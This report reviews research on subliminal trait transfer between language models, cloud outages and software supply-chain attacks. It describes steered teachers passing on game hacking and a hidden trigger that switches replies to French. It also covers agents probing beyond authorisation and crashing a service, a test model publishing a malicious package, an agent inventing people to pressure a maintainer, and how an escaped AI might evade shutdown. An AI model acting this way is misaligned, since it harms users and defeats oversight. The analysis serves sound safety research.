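Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a mechanism for subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in one direction when added to the activations. Blank and colleagues found the teacher's vector by averaging the teacher's activations under the instruction "You love cats" and subtracting the average under a neutral instruction.

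Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a direction that closely matched the teacher's vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

The mechanism also predicts which traits pass to students. In one Qwen model, the vectors for four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not change the model's stated favourite, and students picked up none of these four preferences. The mechanism would also explain why transfer between different models is hard. They represent the same concept with different activations, so a vector that pushes one model towards owls may not do so in another.

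A single steering vector probably does not explain everything a student picks up from its teacher's data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no model could have picked up from the internet. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text, using token probabilities, accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The best steering vector the researchers could build did about as well as the student on ordinary test inputs (39%). On inputs halfway between those used in training, the vector accounted for 11% of the variation and the student for 29%.

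### From favourite animals to cheating

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a disposition to cheat. Their models played a chess program so strong that they could win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board position. The researchers steered a Qwen model until it tried to hack in nearly every game, then trained students on its number lists. The students hacked in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers not steered towards hacking. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher hacked in at least half of them.

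In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names or no name. A developer who tested one of these students without using women's names would have missed the behavior. When the students learned from sampled text instead of token probabilities, the researchers needed 50 times as many lists, and the rate peaked at 17%.

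Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared the training methods directly in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made a Llama model give harmful advice or criticism on medicine and sport, then used it to teach fresh copies of the original model. The teacher gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. An AI filter removed misaligned examples from the text the teacher wrote.

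| Training method | Misaligned answers after training on varied everyday prompts | After training on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy (the student writes, the teacher scores) | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's text with its token probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The mathematics data had more than six times as many examples but passed on far less of the teacher's misbehaviour. Data close to the tasks where the teacher misbehaves therefore seems more dangerous than a larger amount of less related data. In a separate test of the on-policy case, a filter removed 15–20% of what the students wrote during training, including every answer it judged misaligned, but the students became as misaligned as those trained without it. The scores had shifted their behaviour through answers that looked harmless.

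### Must teacher and student share an origin?

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that subliminal learning works only when teacher and student come from the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on that model but not students based on Qwen2.5. Transfer did occur between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the researchers thought these two models had probably started from the same weights. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, slightly loosens the condition to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

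Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the condition is not strict. They used families of small models with public training histories, so they could change one shared feature at a time. Each student learned from number lists, and each had a control that learned from numbers generated by a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the target animal exceeded that of every control, and how much such students gained over their own controls.

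| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Model family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Neither family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

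The last row represents 774 successful runs, where chance would rarely have produced more than 229. But transfer between architectures was much rarer than within one model, and much smaller when it happened. The second row suggests that models drift apart during pretraining, even when they start from identical weights.

These models are tiny by current standards, with 160 million to 1 billion weights in the number-list experiments, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came only after training so long that it damaged the student's command of language, and a practical developer would stop sooner.

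Tests on larger models suggest that transfer is weak or absent. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family on Qwen's answers, which were unrelated to counting. The Nemotron student counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control. But it could reach 80.9% when the researchers taught it to count directly. Feng and colleagues found transfer between different base models through numbers, but describe it as weak.

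In on-policy distillation, however, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tried. In 13 pairs, a teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model. This transfer seems easier to explain than transfer through lists of numbers. Although the training text never mentioned bears, the teacher's scores included a raised probability for the word "bear", which the student could learn directly. When the researchers removed animal names from the scores in a version of the method that uses only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. On-policy distillation also needs models with compatible vocabularies.

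Studies disagree partly because they trained the student differently. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all change named cats 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible adapter (rank 1) named them 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the student with no adapter also picked up the preference strongly. A laboratory test that finds no transfer can therefore fail to predict whether a company will see it when using the same teacher with more data or a small adapter.

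### Ordinary text crosses between model families

Number lists are an extreme case because they leave almost no room for meaning, but ordinary text can also pass on a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 answer everyday questions while favouring one of five subjects, including Catholicism, New York City and Stalin. They used about a hundred keyword rules to remove answers that mentioned the subject. Another AI model, told what to look for, rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer it flagged even once. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the answers that passed both filters still developed a preference for the subject.

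The researchers say that this is not strictly subliminal, because traces of meaning remain. The answers that favoured New York recommended public transport as a remedy for climate change, and those that favoured Stalin repeatedly used the phrase "forging ahead". Some student models acquired a preference close to the intended one, such as Lenin instead of Stalin or Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism. Hints carried by meaning can pass to any model that has learned the same associations from human writing, whatever its weights.

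Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a similar method survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found that people and AI judges can often identify the preference by reading this data. Such text is therefore easier to audit than number lists, provided the reader suspects the right thing.

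A model can even leave its mark on data that it did not write. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started from existing collections in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. As Feng and colleagues describe the method, a model scores each pair as follows:

**score = preference for the chosen answer with a hidden instruction − the same preference without it**

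Here, a model's preference between two answers is the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. If the instruction "You really love owls" raises that preference from 0.2 to 0.9, the pair's score is the increase, 0.7. Training a student on only the highest-scoring pairs gives it a preference for owls, and Tang and colleagues report that this also works when the two models come from different families. Companies that use one model to select or label another's training data should therefore worry about that model's faults as well as those of the data's writer.

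### What a filter or an audit can catch

Filtering still removes visible misbehaviour from the data. To find hidden influence, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that searches for the written instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given dataset. Given number lists from teacher models with favourite animals, SALVE recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven earlier methods never did so, and an eighth did in seven runs. SALVE also identified the trait in some datasets that failed to change the student model, so a developer could use it as a warning before training.

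In those main tests, however, the search used the same model that had generated the numbers, and a company auditing text from a rival's hosted model would not have that model's weights. The auditor must also recognise a bad trait when its description comes up, which is easier for a favourite animal than for a habit of cheating only when nobody is checking.

Testing a student model for only one suspected trait is risky because the teacher's data may strengthen a different trait more. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 traits at a time and found that in 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. By analogy, a teacher that cheats on coding tests might produce a student with a related fault that nobody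 had a test for.

Developers can examine the finished student model instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that training on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in a model's activations (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Production datasets are much larger and more varied, which may blur those signs. The Nature paper also suggests checking where models and their training data came from.

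### Could a fault spread between competing firms?

The laboratory conditions for strong transfer resemble those inside a single company, where an older model may help train its successor and both may come from the same base model. Similar conditions can arise between rivals that build on the same open-weight model. If two start-ups each fine-tune the same Qwen model and one trains its model on answers from the other's, the two models share an origin, though neither company planned it. Most Qwen derivatives are also adapters, for which Feng and colleagues found the strongest transfer.

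A company with its own base model is better protected. If it trains on answers from a rival's hosted model, as in the distillation campaigns against Anthropic's Claude, it will usually get sampled text without the full probabilities, and the two models will differ in weights and architecture. Experiments with number data suggest that little would pass by the hidden route in this case. Ordinary text could still transmit a leaning, and unfiltered answers would transmit visible faults. For example, if a teacher cheats on programming tasks, a student trained on its solutions learns to cheat by imitation.

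Nobody has shown a dangerous disposition passing subliminally from one company's commercial model to another's. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and say they have not established how much the effect matters in production. They did not test whether the larger and more varied datasets companies use would strengthen it.

A hidden fault may also fade as it passes down a chain of models. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues steered teachers towards unsafe answers and distilled students from them using only harmless data. With a Qwen model, at most 61% of the unsafe behaviour reached the students. With a Llama model, 25–32% did, and only after the steering had passed a threshold. If 61% passed at every step, 23% would remain after three steps (0.61³). At 32%, 3% would remain. But one teacher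 can have many students, so the number of affected models could grow while the fault weakened in each. Training could strengthen the fault again if it rewarded the behaviour, as OpenAI's training rewarded some of its agents' unauthorised probing.

A provider that discovers a fault can withdraw the teacher or block a customer's account almost immediately, which stops the flow of new data. But text that others have already collected stays on their computers, and students already trained on it keep what they learned. The students' owners may not know which model wrote the data, especially if they bought it from a third party.

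A misaligned student can be repaired once someone knows it needs repair. Askin and colleagues misaligned several models, then trained them on harmless data with an aligned teacher. All three training methods brought misbehaviour close to the original model's level, without examples that addressed the specific fault. Those models misbehaved openly, so the researchers could see that the repair had worked. A student whose inherited fault appears only on a cue, like the one that answered in French, would be harder to check.

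## Could trouble at one cloud provider take down customers of all kinds?

Trouble at one cloud provider has repeatedly taken down customers of all kinds, usually for less than a day. A company can avoid a faulty AI model, the versions built from it and the data it wrote, and still rent computers from the same provider as the people who run the model. If a part of the provider's system that every customer uses stops working, the company stops too, along with banks, hospitals and online games that have nothing to do with AI. Ordinary accidents caused nearly all the large outages of 2025 and 2026, drone strikes caused one, and none resulted from a loss of control over AI.

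### What customers of a cloud share

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and ready-made software over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European market, according to *الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Citing the research firm Synergy, the article says that worldwide the three companies account for 63% of investment in cloud infrastructure and 48% of the data-centre capacity behind it.

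Providers divide their data centres into *regions*, such as London or Northern Virginia. A region has several *availability zones*, separate sites that should not all fail at once. Customers, known as *tenants*, rent virtual machines, and one physical server may run several tenants' machines. Software on the server keeps the tenants from reading one another's data.

The tenants still depend on services that the provider runs for all of them. An identity service checks who may do what. A naming service (DNS) turns a computer's name into the numeric address that other programs need to reach it. Configuration systems send machines their settings and limits. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs several shared services on its own internal network, including monitoring, naming, authorisation and part of the system that controls virtual machines (AWS, 2021).

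The *control plane* is the set of systems that start, change and stop cloud resources. BTW Media explains that applications can continue existing work while it is briefly down, but they may be unable to get a new machine, have a credential checked or switch to a backup.

### An empty address record at Amazon

Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in Northern Virginia, its most popular cloud region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the naming records of DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of Amazon's own services use. One program regularly writes a plan that lists which machines the database's name should point to. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans, so that the work continues if one fails.

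That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the database's main address, a faster Enactor had installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its older one. The faster one then ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans many generations out of date. This deleted the plan now in use, which left the address record empty, and no Enactor could repair it.

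| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The record goes empty, and new connections to the database fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers find the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record, but new virtual machines still fail to start |
| 5:28 a.m. | New machines start, many without working network connections |
| 5:30 a.m. | Load balancers, which share out traffic, begin to drop connections |
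| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of "unhealthy" machines |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovers |

The database was working again by 2:40 a.m., less than three hours after the fault. Knock-on effects accounted for the rest of the 14.5-hour outage. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a *lease* on each one, which it renews every few minutes with the database's help. While the database was unreachable, the leases ran out. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and had to be queued again. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

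New machines could then start, but another backlog delayed their network settings. The load balancers tested these machines before the settings arrived, marked them as faulty and removed them, then put them back when a later test succeeded. This repeated switching overloaded the testing system, which began to take whole zones' worth of capacity out of service, including healthy machines.

The affected customers had little in common. Tomas (2025), in *AWS Outage Cripples the Internet*, names Snapchat and Roblox among them. Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Some customers' data warehouses stayed unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, 28 hours after the record went empty. But virtual machines already running were unharmed, and customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions could use those.

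### Why the same kind of outage keeps happening

Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Its cloud checks requests against each customer's quotas and policies, and two weeks earlier Google had added code for extra checks. It introduced the code region by region, according to its incident report, which Ventrata posted on a status page. But the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the rollout never tested it. When such a change arrived with some fields left blank, Google's systems copied it around the world "within seconds", according to the report (quoted in Willison, 2025). The new code then tried to use data that didn't exist and crashed, as ThousandEyes explains.

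Two more global failures followed that autumn. On 29 October a faulty configuration change disabled Azure Front Door, the service that routes web traffic for Microsoft and many of its customers. On 18 November a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots doubled in size and exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software that carries its customers' traffic.

The largest outage of 2026 hit Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, on 12 November. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that an update in July had put a defect into the gateway servers that connect users to the service. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used older, weaker machines that were less prone to the problem. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months. Then, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), North American demand peaked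 while maintenance had reduced capacity and the Teams messaging service had shifted its traffic onto the same gateways.

During a Microsoft outage, some servers froze, and the traffic system sent their work to the rest, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding. Spreading all the traffic across the remaining 20% would have put five times the normal load on each. Engineers took about three hours to work out that servers were disappearing and that demand had not risen. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reports disruption in more than 70 countries, including delayed court cases in the United States and a warning of slower prescriptions in Britain. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage.

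| Outage | Shared part that failed | Reach | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Checks on quotas and policies | Worldwide | Over 7 hours |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Naming record of a database | One region, with some effects in others | 14.5 hours |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Web traffic routing | Worldwide | 8 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Bot detection file | Worldwide | 6 hours |
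| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Routes to customers' own internet addresses | A quarter of those address blocks | 6 hours |
| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Power supply | One of London's three zones | 8 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Email gateway servers | Worldwide | 24 hours |

Gradual rollouts gave little protection against faults that appeared only under rare conditions. Missing data was a surprisingly frequent trigger. Amazon's record was empty, Google's policy had blank fields, and in February a Cloudflare clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). The program withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses before engineers stopped it.

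Automatic safeguards also made two of the outages worse. Amazon's health tests took healthy machines out of service, and Microsoft's traffic system overloaded one server after another. Both worked as designed, but their designers had assumed that only a few machines would fail at a time.

### What an outage costs

Most figures for the cost of outages come from asking companies. Haranas cites an Uptime Institute survey in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. Haranas also cites an estimate by the software company New Relic that a serious outage costs $1.85 million an hour. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) reports an estimate from Splunk, part of Cisco, of about $900,000 an hour and $300 million a year for companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest companies.

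Dividing Splunk's yearly figure by its hourly one gives about 333 hours, or two weeks, of downtime per company per year. Large companies don't stop completely for two weeks a year, so most of those hours must be failures of single systems. For Amazon's 14.5-hour outage, the hourly rates imply a loss of $13 million (Splunk) or $27 million (New Relic) for each large company affected. Neither firm measured a particular outage, and either figure could be far too high, since many customers only postpone a purchase, or too low for a company whose systems all failed at once. After Microsoft's outage, the head of a company that sells Microsoft products spoke of "millions and millions of dollars lost" but gave no calculation.

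### When one of the tenants is an AI system

AI developers are cloud customers too: Anthropic rents computers from Amazon and Google, among others, and OpenAI from Microsoft and others. Haranas lists both developers among the organisations affected by Microsoft's November outage, in which Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also failed. A system that disrupted a provider's shared services would therefore affect AI models, the agents that other companies run, and customers who use no AI.

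An out-of-control agent inside one tenant's account normally can't affect those services without administrator credentials, a flaw in the isolation between tenants, or enough traffic to overload one of them. OpenAI's agents took over and crashed Artifactory, but it served only one company, and a large cloud provider presumably defends its identity service much better. No AI agent is known to have disrupted a cloud provider's identity service.

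AI agents that maintain a provider's systems may offer an easier route, because any agent allowed to change the provider's configuration already has the permissions that an intruder would have to steal. Cloudflare's clean-up program, which contained no AI, cut off customers using only its ordinary permissions.

An emergency shutdown could do similar harm. The mildest form is suspending one account, which a provider can do almost at once. Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, reports that Railway, a company that runs other firms' applications, blamed Google for wrongly suspending its account and causing a major outage. If a dangerous agent were running in an account like Railway's, suspending the account would stop the agent but also every other firm's applications there. If the provider didn't know which account the agent was using, or the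 agent had reached the shared services, the provider might have to switch off a zone or a whole region.

Amazon's outage also interfered with shutting down virtual machines. If a physical server's lease had lapsed, nobody could shut down its virtual machines until the server got a new lease. An agent on a machine that was already running would have continued, and the machine's owner might have been unable to shut the machine down in the usual way for up to five and a half hours. Some owners could not sign in to the management website until 1:25 a.m. Amazon could presumably still have cut the network connection or the power, but those methods are cruder and could affect other customers.

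### Do the walls between regions and tenants hold?

Providers design their systems to keep regions and tenants separate, and this does contain some failures. The outages did not give any tenant access to another's data, and OpenAI's agents never got from a customer's application into Modal's own platform. But separating tenants doesn't help when a service they all depend on fails.

Dividing a cloud into regions has a mixed record of containing failures. Most of Amazon's trouble stayed in Northern Virginia, but for an hour and a half, customers of its Redshift data warehouse in every region could not run queries with the usual credentials, because Redshift relied on an identity service there. Some customers also had trouble signing in to manage machines in other regions. At Google, Azure Front Door and Cloudflare, the part that failed was global by design. Microsoft had divided its gateways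 into separate units to contain failures, but another fault kept the divisions from working.

Customers can also undo the separation between zones by arranging to run in only one of them. On 20 October 2026 a power failure took out one of Google's three London zones and left the other two running. ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026) reported disruption to the online services of several banks. EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026) reported that the payments company Revolut listed 27 partly unavailable services in Singapore, and that a Reuters source linked Revolut's problems to the London failure.

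The claim that outages end within a day holds up better. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, although work on the email backlog continued into a second day. The main exception came in March 2026, when drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Weeks later, drones disrupted them again, and customers had to move their work to other sites.

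However, short outages are weak evidence about a loss of control. Amazon and Microsoft reconnected customers as soon as they could, with nothing actively working against the recovery. After a loss of control, a provider would first have to confirm that the AI system was gone from its shared services. If the provider followed Gruetzemacher's advice and kept all restrictions in place until then, a region could stay closed for much longer than a day.

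### What supervisors can do about it

Financial supervisors have gone furthest in treating cloud providers as a shared risk. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how European supervisors, under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), collected registers of financial firms' technology contracts and used them to identify the suppliers the sector depends on most. They identified 19, according to the law firm Katten.

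According to the first annual report under DORA, suppliers caused a third of technology failures (reported by Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). According to the European Central Bank, they caused about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks (reported by EconoTimes (2026) in *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*).

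Britain began its own oversight on 13 July 2026, when the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. These businesses must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

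These powers are narrow. British oversight covers only the services that providers sell to financial firms, and the firms remain responsible for their own arrangements. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators gain over American cloud companies by supervising their EU subsidiaries. The British list includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, but officials in the EU indicated on 2 December that specialist AI developers were likely to come under the same EU oversight as cloud companies (*European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, Business Quarter, 2026).

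The British regime also aims to keep services running. After a loss of control, a regulator might instead need a provider to switch something off quickly with the least harm to other customers. That takes different preparation, such as a tested way to isolate one account.

### Does a second cloud help?

Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reports that clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, are under pressure to use more than one cloud provider. Whether this helps depends on whether their services can run entirely on either provider. Suppose two clouds are each down for 10 hours a year at unrelated times. A service that needs both, perhaps because its database is on one and its website on the other, is down for about 20 hours a year. A service that can run entirely on either one is down only when both fail together,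 about 40 seconds a year (10 × 10 / 8,760 hours).

Few services come near 40 seconds, because the switch can fail and some causes of outages affect both clouds. Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs on several clouds at once, so it does not have to start up a backup during an outage. This makes its customers less dependent on any one cloud, but they all depend on Form3, which is one of the five suppliers that the Treasury added in November.

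Moving to another provider also gets harder when everyone moves at once. If three equal providers each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other two would each have to run at 120% to absorb its work. Microsoft's November outage is a smaller example of the danger. Teams had switched to a set of gateways to escape a fault elsewhere, and those gateways later failed.

Using a second cloud provider could even make an out-of-control AI system harder to contain. If one provider shut down, the owner could move unaffected work to the other, but an agent holding the owner's credentials for both could move there too.

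## How does a fault travel through the software that organisations share?

Organisations that rent from different cloud providers often run the same software, and a fault in that software can reach thousands of them within hours. Once somebody notices, the publisher can usually withdraw the bad version the same day, but repair takes days to months because most of it has to happen on the users' own machines. Most of the evidence comes from attacks by people and from one company's mistake, none of which was a loss of control over AI.

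### Why one component runs in so many places

Programmers build most software from *packages*, ready-made components that other people have written and that anyone can download from a *package registry*, a public online library. npm serves the programming language JavaScript, and PyPI serves Python. Four large registries served 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025, according to figures from the security company Sonatype in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. That is about 27 billion a day, so automated systems must account for much of it.

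Packages also depend on one another, so a company that installs ESLint, a popular tool for checking code, also gets flat-cache and file-entry-cache, two small packages for storing data. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that each had almost 150 million downloads a week in August 2026. Most people who install them have probably never heard of them.

Automatic updates carry new versions to these users. Some suppliers send updates straight to their customers' machines. For packages, many developers use a program such as GitHub's Dependabot, which looks for new versions and proposes installing them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56% of Dependabot's configured checks ran daily and other software automatically accepted about 8% of its proposals.

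A *build system* then fetches the packages, combines them with a company's own code, tests the result and often publishes it. To do this, it needs stored *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that let it upload new versions or control the company's cloud computers. A malicious package that runs there for a few seconds can copy them. If the company publishes packages, whoever controls the malicious package can then release bad versions under the company's name, spreading the problem to its users.

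A bad version of a trusted package can do far more harm than a new malicious package that few people install. The data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Legitimate packages that intruders had taken over made up 7% of these packages but more than 99% of the recorded downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. The download counts were monthly snapshots, so they show how many installations were at risk, not how many machines received a bad version.

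### Quick to withdraw, slow to repair

| Event | Reach | From release to withdrawal or discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in more than 60 countries | A week | Ten days at the shipping company Maersk, longer elsewhere |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 18,000 organisations | About nine months | Months |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million machines | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of machines |
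| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Nearly 500 packages | Days | Each victim had to replace its own credentials |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | At least 444 packages | 100 minutes for the first package, over seven hours for some others | Each victim had to replace its own credentials |

CrowdStrike, a security company, caused the fastest of these failures by mistake. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty file to the Windows computers that its software protects. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but 8.5 million machines crashed, an average of about 110,000 for each minute the file was available. Many of them could not start properly to download the corrected file, so people had to repair them one by one. The repairs took more than nine days.

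NotPetya did more lasting damage because it destroyed data. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers. The SolarWinds intruders were much stealthier and went further into the systems of only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, less than 1% of the organisations that had installed the corrupted update. The rest still had to find out whether the intruders had gone further into their systems.

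### The self-spreading packages of 2025 and 2026

Shai-Hulud is a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It steals credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. GitHub learned of it on 14 September 2025 (GitHub, *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, 2025). Two days later it had affected nearly 500 packages, including some from CrowdStrike (Pandya, van der Zee and Brown, *Updated and Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Targets CrowdStrike npm Packages*, 2025). A second version in November reached 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this version could erase a user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, though there is no evidence that it did so in every infection.

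The attacks became faster in 2026. Within six minutes on 11 May, a related worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The worm's code became public the next day, and copycats soon used it. In June, attackers compromised at least 32 packages from the business software company Red Hat. Databricks found only a few hijacked packages a month outside the large waves of May, June and August, so a quiet month is a poor guide to the next one.

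ChainDrop, the August wave, began when an attacker took over one developer's GitHub account. According to Likhith's timeline, the first infected package, a storage tool called keyv, appeared at 09:35 UTC on 4 August. Three minutes later the worm was spreading by itself. By 13:20 it had infected 433 more packages, about two a minute, including some associated with the delivery company Deliveroo and the data company Qlik. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the combined installations of the affected packages at two billion a month.

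The first public warning came at 10:17, and npm began withdrawing bad versions at 10:39. But nearly nine in ten of the packages that the worm infected on its own appeared at 10:39 or later. Withdrawing the first packages could not stop the worm because it already had other publishers' credentials. At 18:10, npm was still serving bad versions of two packages to anyone who requested the latest release.

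The number of machines that ran the worm is much less certain. At its usual rate, keyv would have had about 1.5 million downloads in the 100 minutes before npm restored the old version. Many projects specify a particular older version, so far fewer downloads must have contained the worm. Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 environments and found 453 public repositories that matched the worm's pattern of stolen data. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages, while the security company Aikido counted at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*.

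### Model repositories and coding agents

Repositories of AI models work much like package registries. A model's weights are only numbers, but people often download them together with small programs that load them, and those programs can do anything the user can.

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. Its description was almost identical to the original's, and it included a program that installed software on Windows computers to steal passwords and other data. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy was downloaded more than 200,000 times before Hugging Face removed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.

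HiddenLayer thinks somebody had almost certainly inflated the figures to make the repository look trustworthy. The download count therefore does not measure how many people were affected, and downloading the files did nothing unless the user also ran the program. If Databricks' result for npm also holds for models, taking over a popular, genuine repository would be much worse than creating a fake one. It could affect everyone who fetched the latest files, including people who build derivative models.

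AI coding agents are a newer way for faults to spread. An agent adding a feature may choose, install and run a package within seconds, on a machine that holds its user's credentials. This removes a pause in which a person might have noticed something odd. Agents that run on the same model may also tend to choose the same packages, which would concentrate the risk further.

Attackers now exploit AI tools. ChainDrop left files in its victims' projects that would run when somebody started an AI coding assistant there, even if that person installed no package. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes how, in October, hackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a component that connects programs to many AI models. Google Cloud saw a criminal group try to use compromised AI software to get further into its victims' systems. But these attacks are still a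 small part of the problem, since only 1–4% of the malicious packages in the Databricks study each month targeted AI developers' credentials.

### What an uncontrolled AI would add

The closest case so far is the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI during one of Anthropic's tests. The package was new and did not copy itself, so it spread far less than ChainDrop.

If an AI system escaped control and attacked shared software, the best comparison may be the attack on XZ Utils, a data-compression tool that many Linux computers use. Somebody spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it, then added a hidden way into other people's machines. A programmer noticed it in March 2024, about five weeks after its release, before it had reached most users. Few human attackers have the patience to spend two years on one component, but an AI system could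 run hundreds of such efforts in parallel. In the UK tests, an agent invented several people to put pressure on a maintainer, but the attempt failed.

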